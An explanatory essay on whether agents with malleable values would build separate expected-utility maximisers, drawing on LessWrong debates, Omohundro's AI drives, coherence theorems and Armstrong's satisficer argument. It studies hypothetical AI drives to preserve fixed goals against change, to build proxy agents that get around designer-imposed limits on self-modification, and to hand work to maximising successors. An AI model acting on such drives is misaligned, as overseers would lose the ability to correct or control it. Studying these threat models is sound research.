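# Can bounded agents build separate expected-utility maximisers without changing themselves, and does it matter for AI risk?

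## The question and the terms it uses

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that scores every possible state of the world with a fixed utility function and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Economists and decision theorists use it to model ideal rational choice, and many writers on AI risk use it to model what could go wrong. A capable system with one fixed goal would have reason to gather resources, improve itself and stop anyone from changing the goal, because these steps help with almost any goal. People could lose most of what they care about as a side effect.

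Other writers reject the model. They point out that neither humans nor other animals are maximisers, and argue that a mind with ordinary mixed and shifting values would not agree to become one. If capable minds are generally like that, arguments that assume maximisers seem to overstate the danger. The usual reply is that an agent can build a separate maximiser without changing its own values. The dispute is about how well this reply answers the objection.

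### The exchange of 2023

Both positions were stated plainly in spring 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. On 4 March, in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a pseudonymous member, DragonGod (2023), questioned the habit of imagining future AI as strongly coherent. Informally, a strongly coherent system has terminal goals (things it wants for their own sake) that never change. More formally, its decisions come close to picking, out of all available actions, the one that maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod saw no strong coherence in humans or animals, thought deep learning unlikely to produce it, and suspected that it might be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. DragonGod ended the post by calling these views low-confidence speculation, and also admitted to being a novice in machine learning.

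DragonGod replaced fixed goals with shard theory, an account by Quintin Pope and a researcher who posts as TurnTrout. It treats values as “contextual influences on decision making”, which reinforcement strengthens or weakens. The main evidence came from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably spread because they helped animals survive and breed, yet animals care about these things directly rather than as a means to more descendants. So natural selection, which favours a single criterion, produced creatures with many separate attachments. This is decent evidence about what a selection process produces, but much weaker evidence about what its products go on to make, a question commenters soon raised.

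A commenter called cfoster0 supplied the step about self-modification, meaning an agent changing its own values or decision procedure. cfoster0 argued that agents with contextual values would resolve the conflicts they noticed among the things they cared about, but would neither need nor want to become maximisers in every context, because that would require rewriting themselves against preferences they already had. DragonGod used this argument to challenge another participant, who expected the AI systems that decide humanity's future to be coherent maximisers. DragonGod asked for a yes or no answer on whether that participant would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser with a simple utility function.

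One commenter bypassed the pill, arguing that such agents “could avoid modifying themselves, but still build external things that are expected utility maximizers”. The claim worth defending would be that agents with malleable values never build coherent optimisers, which is much stronger than what DragonGod had said. The commenter thought it was close to claiming that such agents will never build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad, human-like competence) to a new design, which humans were then trying to do.

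The participant who was asked the pill question had already described something similar. On this view, humans are not fully coherent because the shortest route from evolved animals to a coherent agent is to build a more coherent successor.

DragonGod answered by pointing to a second post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, published on 11 April, which includes the claim about self-modification. The commenter repeated the objection under that post. DragonGod also argued that nobody knows how to build a competent maximiser even on purpose, but this is a point about engineering, not about what agents want.

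### Expected utility, with numbers

The economist's model of choice starts from a ranking. In a Cambridge University Press text on rationality, preferences and utility theory, a preference for beer over coffee on a hot afternoon is shorthand for preferring the complete state of the world in which one drinks the beer. The agent considers which actions it believes feasible and takes whichever stands highest in a ranking that it already has. Expected utility extends this to actions with uncertain results:

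EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over all states s

Here a is an action, s is a state of the world that might follow, P(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to s if it takes a, and U(s) is the score of s. A maximiser calculates EU for each available action, or comes close to doing so, and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose a system manages an island, and its utility function is the number of trees alive there in ten years. It can plant its seedlings either on a ridge or in a valley that floods. Planting on the ridge gives a 90 per cent chance of 100 trees and a 10 per cent chance of none, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Planting in the valley gives a 50 per cent chance of 200 trees and a 50 per cent chance of none, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100. The system plants in the valley, despite the greater risk of ending up with no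 trees. It would do so even if it had to clear a village first, because its utility function counts only trees.

If the utility function is instead the square root of the number of trees, the ridge scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the valley scores 0.5 × 14.1, or about 7.1, so the system plants the ridge. The island and the system's skill at forecasting are the same as before. Any caution the system shows, and any concern for villages, has to come from U.

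### Why the utility function must be fixed and range over states

Without some restriction on U, every agent meets the definition, as Rohin Shah (2018) shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. An agent's policy specifies the action it would take after every possible history of events. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises U whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both count as expected-utility maximisers, though neither has a goal in any ordinary sense.

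AI Impacts (2021), a research group that studies the future of AI, also observes that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up in the same place with less money. The airline could claim to have exploited the traveller, who may simply have wanted to visit Paris and come home. If an agent can have preferences over whole histories, no sequence of choices counts as a mistake.

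That reading would make the question trivial. DragonGod's agents with malleable values would already be maximisers simply because they act, so they could hardly refuse to become maximisers. Building any device, even a toaster, would also count as building a maximiser.

Two conditions keep the question from being trivial. First, the utility function must range over states, which Shah describes as snapshots of the world at a particular time. Such a function cannot assign value to the round trip to Paris itself. If the traveller ends up back where they started but poorer, and money counts for anything, the trip was a loss. Second, the function must stay the same over time and across contexts. If it could change at every moment, one could always pick, for each moment, a function that ranked the agent's actual choice highest, and any behaviour would again count as maximising utility.

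A maximiser also differs from a person who sometimes reasons with utilities in that its utility function is fixed. TurnTrout, whom DragonGod quotes, calls utility “a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations”. Somebody who cares about both dogs and diamonds can use utility to avoid plans that waste resources and leave fewer of each. That doesn't mean they have one utility function for every context.

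Shah acknowledges that restricting utility functions to states has drawbacks. Utility functions over snapshots cannot express everything people care about, such as whether somebody won a game fairly, which depends on how the game went. There is also no reason to assume in advance that an AI system will have such a function. The restriction is also incomplete, because if the description of a state may include a full log of everything the agent has done, a utility function over states can still depend on history. DragonGod's comments refer to a “simple” utility function, which would exclude most such cases, though nobody in the thread said how simple it must be.

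The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function is a good reply to people who deduce dangerous goals from intelligence, but it has much less force against the worry that an intelligent agent might build a maximiser on purpose. Shah denies that one can infer goals from intelligence alone, but expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down explicitly must be fairly simple. Someone who sets out to build a maximiser would typically write down such a function and make a machine that pursues it.

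### Two senses of “bounded”

People call an agent bounded for two different reasons, and arguments about building maximisers go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

From here on, "bounded agent" has its more common meaning of an agent with limited computation and knowledge, whose choices can therefore only approximate any ideal. The theory of expected utility rests on axioms about consistent preference, and MacIver (2014) notes in a blog post that people generally presume these axioms apply to "logically omniscient" beings. Such a being knows everything its beliefs imply and can answer any purely logical question at once, which no actual decision-maker can do. For example, a chess player can know the rules perfectly without knowing the best moves in every position, even though the rules determine them.

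The other sense concerns what an agent wants. An agent has limited aims if it wants only so much of a thing, wants it only in some circumstances, or is satisfied once a result is good enough. Limited aims are independent of computing power. A system could plan better than any human and want only to keep a warehouse tidy, and a poor planner could have unlimited aims.

Whether an agent would gain anything by making a maximiser depends mainly on how limited its aims are, since an agent that wants only a little may have no reason to create something that wants as much as possible. Whether it could make one that worked, and check that it would keep pursuing the right goal, depends on the agent's computational limits. Anyone trying to design an agent that will not build a maximiser faces both problems, because they must limit what the agent wants and also foresee what it might make.

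The maximiser's computation is limited too, and no physical machine can evaluate the sum above over every state of the world. If only exact maximisation counted, the answer would trivially be that nobody can build a maximiser. DragonGod's definition rightly allows for approximation, because a system that reliably pursues one fixed function over states, despite some errors, is close enough to a maximiser to raise the worries people have about them.

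### Becoming a maximiser and building one

Malleable values depend on context and change with experience. A nurse may be patient on the ward and short-tempered at home, and ten years of nursing may change her idea of a good death. On DragonGod's view, no fixed ranking of states underlies these values. The contrast with a fixed goal predates 2023. Vladimir Nesov commented on *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, a 2022 post by nostalgebraist about minds organised around a fixed goal, that such a goal and human values are strategically different kinds of value.

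An agent with malleable values could create a maximiser in two ways. It could modify itself, replacing its own values with a fixed utility function, as the pill would do. Or it could act as a builder, keeping its own values and making a separate system, the built optimiser. The built optimiser pursues its fixed goal even if the builder later changes its mind.

The line between changing oneself and building a separate maximiser is clear for humans, since nobody can yet edit a brain into a maximiser but many people write software. It is less clear for software agents. Suppose an AI system copies itself, retrains the copy to pursue a fixed function, hands its work to the copy and shuts down. The original never changed its own values, but a maximiser has in effect replaced it. An agent that refuses self-modification because it wants its present values to keep guiding events has the same reason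 to refuse this, though an agent that only dislikes having its own mind altered does not.

### Possible, likely, important

The commenter claims only that a bounded agent with malleable values “could” build a working maximiser. If so, it does not follow that there will be no maximisers just because such agents won't turn themselves into maximisers. But the possibility of building one does not show that anyone will. DragonGod had made the same point earlier in the thread about expected-utility maximisation in general.

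How likely it is that someone builds a maximiser depends on other factors, such as who would want one, how much it would cost compared with the alternatives, and whether anyone would try to stop it. Human efforts to build AGI are limited evidence, because they show that agents with malleable values will try to build new kinds of mind, but not whether the result would maximise a single fixed utility function.

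A further question is whether such a machine would matter for AI risk. The participant who was asked the pill question combined all three claims in one forecast. AI systems that were not maximisers might slowly disempower humanity over 20 to 40 years, but about five years in, somebody would find the clever trick needed to build a maximiser (or something that would become one), and people would die quickly. This forecast is right only if the trick exists, somebody finds it in time, and the resulting machine is far more dangerous than the systems already at work. The participant declined to explain why they thought such a machine was feasible, partly because doing so might help others build it, so readers have little basis for checking even whether the trick exists.

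None of the three claims implies either of the others. A maximiser might be easy to build and certain to appear but change little, because it was weak or because other AI systems already controlled what it needed. A maximiser might also be unlikely to be built but still deserve most of the worry, if it would be too powerful for anyone to switch off.

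## Why refusing to become a maximiser does not rule out building one

DragonGod's challenge assumes that agents with malleable values would refuse the pill. According to an older line of argument, however, any agent that does not maximise expected utility wastes some of what it cares about, so a capable agent that can rewrite itself will become a maximiser without being offered the pill. If so, there is no refusal to explain, and it matters much less whether such agents could also build maximisers.

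### The pressure to become coherent

The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. By a drive he means a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. Improving its own software would make it play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to try. But a careless edit could also have a lasting effect on what it cares about. Before changing anything, the robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are, since its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions will make their own edits, so it does best to write the goals down clearly, and Omohundro thinks they will end up as a utility function.

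He thinks so because an agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser is, he argues, open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. The simplest way to lose them is through a circular preference. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives an example with prices. An agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If it sets out with $1,500, it comes back with $1,350, and after ten laps it has nothing. Suppose a utility function over cities and money produced these choices. It would have to satisfy

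U(San Francisco, $1,500) < U(San Jose, $1,450) < U(Berkeley, $1,400) < U(San Francisco, $1,350)

so it would rank being in San Francisco with less money above being there with more. An agent that prefers more money to less has to drop at least one of its three travel preferences or keep paying. People call this a money pump, since somebody selling the tickets could run the agent round the loop until its money ran out. (Ngo himself doubts that such loops reveal much about real agents, for the reason that applied to the traveller to Paris: the agent may value the journey.)

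Omohundro expects other agents to supply some of the pressure. Traders look for irrational rivals and take their money, and competing species exploit each other's mistakes. Competitors only exploit weaknesses they have already found, but a system that can inspect its own code can also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them if doing so does not take too many resources.

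Once a system is a maximiser, the same reasoning gives it a reason to stay one, because a future self with a different utility function would pursue different goals. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, or take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. In a conflict, a system might add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the revised function to an opponent as a deterrent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on his website, adds that a destitute system might let a marketer pay it to change its goals.

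All this is meant to hold for almost every sufficiently powerful system. Katja Grace defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence alone rules out no behaviour. Grace replies that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. Coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits its actual preferences, and an observer doesn't change those by inventing a utility function that the behaviour maximises.

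Grace imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and cannot attend the classes that the extra money was for. If the program cares about gym access and money, rather than this particular sequence of deals, and weighs them differently from one deal to the next, it has reason to change how it decides. Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent close to where it began. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to end up with an unrelated goal. The repaired agent will waste less, and so pursue its goals more forcefully.

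Grace does not know how strong the force towards coherence is, and observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In a note, she also doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights. Her account includes pressures that don't depend on an agent's consent, since its makers may make it more coherent or coherent agents may outcompete it. The pill tests only whether an agent would reform itself. An agent that would never take it might still build machines and have reasons to want them to be coherent.

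### What the theorems leave out

Both Omohundro and Grace take it that failing to maximise expected utility is costly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved this. The theorem that people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. Somebody's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they obey four axioms:

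- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

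The theorem is not about losing money, so connecting it with exploitation requires a separate argument that agents who break each axiom will pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley mainly targets completeness because the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume it.

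Someone can choose between any two options and still have incomplete preferences, because lacking a preference is not always the same as being indifferent. Suppose a woman has no preference between a violin and a boat. If she is indifferent, adding £100 to the violin should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to give the boat the same score as both the violin alone and the violin with £100, even though she prefers the violin with £100 to the violin alone.

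A trader could now try to money-pump her. She starts with the violin and £100, swaps both for the boat, and then swaps the boat for the violin alone, losing £100. But her preferences never required either swap. She can adopt a rule of never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already turned down, in which case she keeps the boat. Thornley argues that this rule protects her against every money pump used to argue for completeness. It also never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. A bounded agent often won't know what trades are coming. It may then lose money, but the loss can be blamed on its ignorance, which completing its preferences would not remove.

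*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, is the best answer to Thornley. Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems that people could safely shut down, so the question had some practical importance. Wentworth once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, but here he argues that an agent with such preferences could do better by completing them. He and Lorell model the agent as a committee of two people who share a pizza. The committee gets random offers to trade its current pizza for another, and either member can veto a trade.

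| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can remain stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. So that neither loses, they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the odds so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. Suppose the contract moves 6 per cent of their evenings from mushroom to anchovy and another 6 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. Overall, they have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 6 per cent of evenings. John gains 0.06 × (3 − 2) = 0.06 and David gains 0.06 × (2 − 1) = 0.06. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such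 gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit or modify itself until a single utility function describes it.

The post presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and lists several weaknesses. The two eaters ignore the future whenever they consider a trade, but plan for it when they sign the contract. If they expected different offers, they might not find odds that suited both. Thornley objected in a comment under the post that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that rejects any trade either member ranks lower. He agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies. But the rule that saved the woman with the boat would also help here. The committee could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, while refusing to go from pepperoni back to mushroom by way of anchovy. It would then get the benefit of the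 contract while its preferences remained incomplete.

No theorem shows that a capable agent must become a maximiser, and the case for expecting it to do so is considerably weaker than Omohundro suggested. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is much stronger for a machine whose designer settles its preferences beforehand and which then trades without looking ahead, a case they mention. A designer may have good reason to complete such a machine's preferences, and can do so while leaving their own incomplete.

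### The case for refusing the pill

If nothing forces an agent to become a maximiser, whether it becomes one depends on what it wants. DragonGod's second post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, includes the premise that the agent would refuse, and supports it with two ideas about human values. They are complex, so no short formula captures them, and they are fragile, so a formula that leaves out even one important part may produce a future of little worth. A pill that replaced a person's values with a simple utility function would therefore destroy most of what the person cares about. The person would refuse the pill because they would judge it by the values they have before taking it.

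This argument depends on the agent judging outcomes by its present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what its changes will lead to and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Suppose the system that manages an island and counts trees could adopt a new function that awards 1,000 points to any state. It expects 100 trees if it declines and ten if it accepts, since it would then have no reason to plant any. By its current function, declining scores 100 and accepting scores 10. If it used the new function to evaluate the future in which it had changed, accepting would score 1,000 and it would accept. An agent with malleable values has no single current function, but it can make the same mistake by looking forward to how satisfied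 it would feel as a maximiser and forgetting that most of what satisfies it now would be gone.

People do want to be less conflicted, and cfoster0's comment under *Contra “Strong Coherence”* allows for this. As agents become more coherent, the contextual influences on their choices interfere with each other less, but the agents don't need one utility function for every context. The traveller in the $50 loop can stop losing money by dropping the preference for San Francisco over Berkeley. This change settles how the traveller ranks three cities without setting an exchange rate between living in Berkeley and keeping a promise to a friend. A traveller who values friendship in its own way would object to an edit that imposed such a rate.

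It is harder to say how far such repairs would go. A commenter on DragonGod's second post asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that made them a bit more coherent, or one that made them a bit less. DragonGod said no to both, but would gladly edit particular desires that got in the way of values they endorsed on reflection. The commenter replied that such edits make a person more coherent, and asked where a long series of them would lead. In the earlier thread, another participant predicted that a superintelligent agent would see its tangle of contextual influences and refine them into something more like a utility function to get more of what it wanted. DragonGod answered that this assumed what was in dispute.

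DragonGod is right about that, but the question about the series of edits remains open. An agent could approve each of a thousand small changes and end up far more coherent than it began. But someone who removes only the conflicts that trouble them has no reason to end up with a *simple* utility function, and could keep most of their values. A commenter also cited a survey in which experts rated more intelligent entities as less coherent, with a single ant near the coherent end and a human near the incoherent end. This is weak evidence against a drift towards coherence because, as another commenter objected, the experts may have been rating how simple an entity's behaviour looks.

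The case for refusing the single, drastic pill is therefore strong. It is not yet clear how much of that case applies to an agent that builds a maximiser without changing itself.

### Which reasons apply to building

Omohundro had noticed the difference by 2008. In his talk he imagined designers who tried to stop a system from improving itself by giving it a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. He suggested that the system might build “proxy agents” to do the computations it could not bring itself to do internally. His system already wants the improvement and is looking for a way around its revulsion, whereas DragonGod's agent does not want to be a maximiser. But both object to changing themselves, and that objection may not extend to what they build.

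In one sentence of the second post, DragonGod says that a similar argument "might extend" to agents constructing maximisers. The most important reason for refusing the pill does extend, up to a point. Someone who takes the pill stops acting on their present values, and their work, money and influence then serve something else. A builder keeps its values and can go on acting on them. But if it makes a machine powerful enough to decide what happens to everyone, it loses nearly all chance of doing so. By the builder's values, the outcome may be as bad as taking the pill, or worse, since one converted person might have had far less power than the machine.

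In a note to his essay on coherence, Ngo considers the extremes. If an agent has no power to put its utility function into effect, it makes no difference what the function changes to. If it has complete control over the world, no change could improve the outcome by its current function, and many would make it worse. He is writing about changes to an agent's own utility function, but the point applies equally well to what an agent builds. Let s be the share of the future that the built optimiser will shape. Let B be how good the future would be, by the builder's present values, if the builder and others like it went on shaping it, and let O be how good it would be if the optimiser shaped all of it. If G is the benefit of having the optimiser's services, building is worthwhile when

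G > s × (B − O)

Say that B is 100, O is 10 and G is 5. If an optimiser schedules deliveries for one firm and shapes a hundredth of what the builder cares about, the builder loses 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, which is less than G, so it gains by making the optimiser. If the optimiser comes to control half of what matters, the loss is 45. The break-even share is 5 ÷ 90, or about 6 per cent. The formula is crude, since influence does not divide into neat shares and an agent with malleable values may have no settled figure for B. It also treats s as known, when a builder may badly underestimate how far its machine's influence will spread. Still, it shows why goal preservation cannot support a general refusal to build, since s stays small while the optimiser is confined, and the builder's values still determine almost everything.

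Even a large s need not be a reason to refuse if O is high. The commenter who first raised the possibility of building a maximiser developed this idea under DragonGod's second post. Optimisers with fixed goals could act like laws of nature in worlds where people with malleable values live, preventing catastrophes and otherwise leaving the people alone. The fixed goal might even refer to whatever those people eventually came to value. The optimisers would be only instruments for supporting the people's lives, which would contain everything worth having. An agent that found this attractive could build an extremely powerful maximiser because of its own malleable values, and still refuse with horror to become one. But if nobody could specify such a goal, or make a machine that kept to it, O would be low again.

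People also refuse the pill because they like being the way they are. They may value being able to change their minds, or loving particular people without calculating whether to. Taking a pill that removed these traits would be a loss even if the world went just as well afterwards. This reason hardly applies to building a separate maximiser. A chess player who loves playing by intuition might refuse to have their mind replaced with an engine's, but still use an engine to check their games. The reason could apply if the builder thought it wrong to create such a mind, or if relying on the machine gradually changed the builder. But these worries depend on the particular machine and how it is used, and many machines would raise neither.

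To become a maximiser in every context, an agent would also have to settle every conflict among its values, including conflicts between things it has never compared. One commenter on DragonGod's second post pointed out that computing a coherent version of incoherent preferences appears to be difficult, and an agent with limited computation may sensibly leave most of its conflicts alone. An agent that builds a maximiser can skip this work. It can give the machine a function that counts trees without first deciding how many trees a friendship is worth. Building a capable machine could still take enormous resources, but an agent that can't make its own values coherent may well be able to do it. As Grace notes, the force towards coherence depends on how much effort reform takes, which depends on the tools available. Humans have far better tools for writing software than for rewriting their brains.

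Finally, an agent may refuse the pill because it does not need it. If Thornley is right, it can have incomplete preferences and still never lose money for nothing. That removes one reason to become a maximiser, but it is no reason not to build one, because most agents want much more than protection from certain loss. A merchant whom nobody can cheat may still want a machine that finds better bargains. The merchant also has reason to keep that machine consistent with their own preferences. In another of Grace's examples, someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and their AI system, which values red balls more on Tuesdays, then buys one for $15 on a Tuesday. The system may be perfectly coherent, but together the person and the system have done worse than they could have. To avoid such losses, a builder may give its machine values more stable than the builder's own.

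DragonGod could accept all this and still be right about natural minds. If evolution and training produce generally intelligent agents with malleable values, and these agents decline to become maximisers, then expected-utility maximisation describes them poorly. But assessing AI risk also requires knowing what these agents will build.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Decision theorists who study self-modifying agents use two terms to distinguish refusing to change from refusing to build. An agent is reflectively consistent if it does not prefer to change its own design, so it is content to continue as it is or be replaced by an agent of the same kind. Reflective stability is stricter. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as stable in some respect if, when it can modify its own code or construct a successor, it will only construct one that thinks similarly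 in that respect. The definition is meant to cover both self-modification and the construction of successors.

A machine that values only paperclips has a stable goal, because it expects that any successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. An agent that is satisfied with any good enough result is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of a maximiser whose results would be good enough. An agent with malleable values that refuses the pill is also reflectively consistent, at least about having malleable values. DragonGod's argument rules out maximisers only if such agents are reflectively stable as well, and the reasons for refusing the pill do not show that they are. Those reasons come closest to showing it when the system the agent would build would take over everything the agent cares about.

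Except in odd cases such as Omohundro's, a maximiser has reason to make sure that its successors share its goal. An agent with malleable values might make more agents like itself, but it might equally make a maximiser. So if both kinds keep building successors, a shift from malleable agents to maximisers is easier than a shift back. This applies to successors that take over an agent's work, not to every tool it builds. A paperclip maximiser would build a wire cutter with no goals at all, though it is not always clear when a tool becomes a subagent.

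### Cases near the line

Suppose an agent needs to plan a journey and runs a program that compares every route by a fixed measure of time and cost. The program reports the best route and stops. For the few seconds it runs, it is very like a maximiser, though it chooses among answers and does not act on the world. The agent can ignore the answer, and the agent alone decides whether to travel. No reason for refusing the pill counts against using such a program. The case is different if the agent asks broader questions and stops checking the answers. Someone who asks a planner each morning how to spend the day, and always follows its answer, is governed by the planner's measure of a good day nearly as much as if they had taken the pill, though they could still stop asking.

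Delegating to a system that runs for years poses a particular problem for a builder whose values can change. Suppose the builder puts the tree-counting system in charge of the island and leaves. Five years later, the builder has come to care more about the island's birds, some of which need open ground, but the system is still planting trees. Even if the system's goal matched the builder's values exactly on the first day, the two would diverge as experience changed the builder's values, because the system's goal is fixed. A builder that can still stop or rewrite the system can bring it back in line with its current values. Without that power, it has in effect committed its future self to the values it held on the day of the launch. It therefore has the same reason to hesitate as it had to refuse the pill, though here the loss is limited to what the system controls, which is only a small island.

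When a software agent hands its work to a successor with a fixed goal and shuts down, it puts as much of the future at stake as it would by taking the pill, and no builder remains to correct the successor. If the agent valued being the way it was, it loses that too. The only advantage over the pill that might remain is the saved effort, since the agent can write a simple function for the successor without settling its own conflicts. A bounded agent might still refuse the pill and then build this successor, because it may fail to notice that the two have nearly the same result.

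When an agent edits a copy of itself, it is unclear who is changing. If a software agent duplicates itself, replaces the duplicate's values with a fixed utility function, and continues to run alongside it, the original has kept its values. But it now shares the world with an equally capable optimiser, so s may be anywhere from small, if the original keeps control of the money and the computers, to nearly the whole, if the copy outcompetes it. Between the copying and the editing, there were also two agents with malleable values, one of which was about to receive the pill. The copy had the same values as the original, so it had the same reasons to refuse and would have done so. An original that cares about its copies as it cares about itself will therefore refuse to make a maximiser in this way. It could still write one from scratch, because no existing mind would lose its values.

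## When an agent with limited aims gains by making a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent with limited aims may become a maximiser, because that can be the easiest way to get enough. On this argument, an agent that would be content with nine paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal in writing on AI risk) may become a maximiser even though it does not need a machine that makes as many as it can.

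### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's agent is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Its utility U is the number of paperclips, and its threshold is 9. It is therefore content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, whereas a maximiser would go on making more. This moderation is what makes satisficers look safe. Armstrong's case against them rests on an inequality:

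E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

A satisficer sometimes passes over the decision a maximiser would make, which lowers its expected utility. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser, which would carry out that plan or a better one. Either way it reaches the threshold, and if it can easily edit its own code, the edit may be less work than the plan. Armstrong concluded that unless programmers wrote extremely good rules against such self-modification, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

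He allows for one exception, since other agents might penalise a maximiser for being one. The inequality also assumes that the two agents are equally capable and that U means the same thing for both. A clumsy maximiser could easily make fewer paperclips than a skilful satisficer. Assuming equal capability is reasonable when a satisficer rewrites only its decision rule, because its knowledge and skills carry over. Someone who builds a maximiser from scratch has to supply those as well.

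If the assumption holds, the inequality is the same whether the maximiser is the satisficer after rewriting itself or a separate machine.

### Sally on the game show

The inequality leaves open whether a satisficer ever *needs* a maximiser. A commenter under Armstrong's post, BruceyB, described a case (a contrived one, as BruceyB admitted) in which it does. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10 instead. Sally knows the rules. She also knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough for her. Before the toss, her prospects are:

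- If Sally plays as a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
- If Sally plays as a maximiser: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser because only a maximiser reaches her threshold. Satisficers are often reflectively consistent, meaning that they are content with their own design, but Sally is not in this case.

The example works only if Sally's threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. In that range she needs to change because she settles too early, for a prize that meets her threshold but does not make up for the times she loses the toss. If her threshold were 8.5 or lower, her prospects as a satisficer would already be good enough. If it were above 9, she would refuse the first prize without any rewriting and do exactly as well as a maximiser. Another commenter made the general point that a satisficer still below its threshold can make the choices a maximiser would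 make.

Now suppose that Sally cannot rewrite herself, but the show lets contestants send somebody in their place. She writes a program that always takes the larger number of paperclips, and sends it on stage. If it wins the toss, it refuses the 9 and takes 10, so Sally's expected number is again 9. She has reached her threshold without changing, and would still take the 9 if she were on stage herself. Even if she liked being easily pleased and was unwilling to become a maximiser, she could send the program without regret.

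But Sally doesn't need a maximiser for this. She could send a cousin with a note that read "refuse the first prize", and the cousin would do equally well. She could also go herself, if she could choose a plan before the toss and stick to it. Commenters pointed out that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy in advance and follows it, already works like this. One of them added that such an agent would still differ from a maximiser, because it could choose among the policies that reach its threshold in the same way it did before.

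A maximiser is more useful than a note when Sally cannot predict the game. Suppose she has signed up for a hundred shows and will learn the rules of each only on stage. She cannot write down the right answers in advance, but a single program that always goes for the most paperclips will handle every show. Similarly, Armstrong says in an addition to his post that a satisficer with limited computation may find it a useful precaution to turn itself into a maximiser if it is unsure that it can work out all the right strategies beforehand. If so, limited computation can make a maximiser more attractive to an agent with limited aims, if the agent can make one.

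### Helpers that carry on

Sally's program does no harm because the show ends and there is nothing left for it to win. Most real-world tasks have no such ending. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a satisficer could build a maximiser, for instance if its designers had not given it the ability to modify its own code. The commenter added that the satisficer might build a self-copying paperclip factory, which would be nothing like a maximiser but still extremely dangerous.

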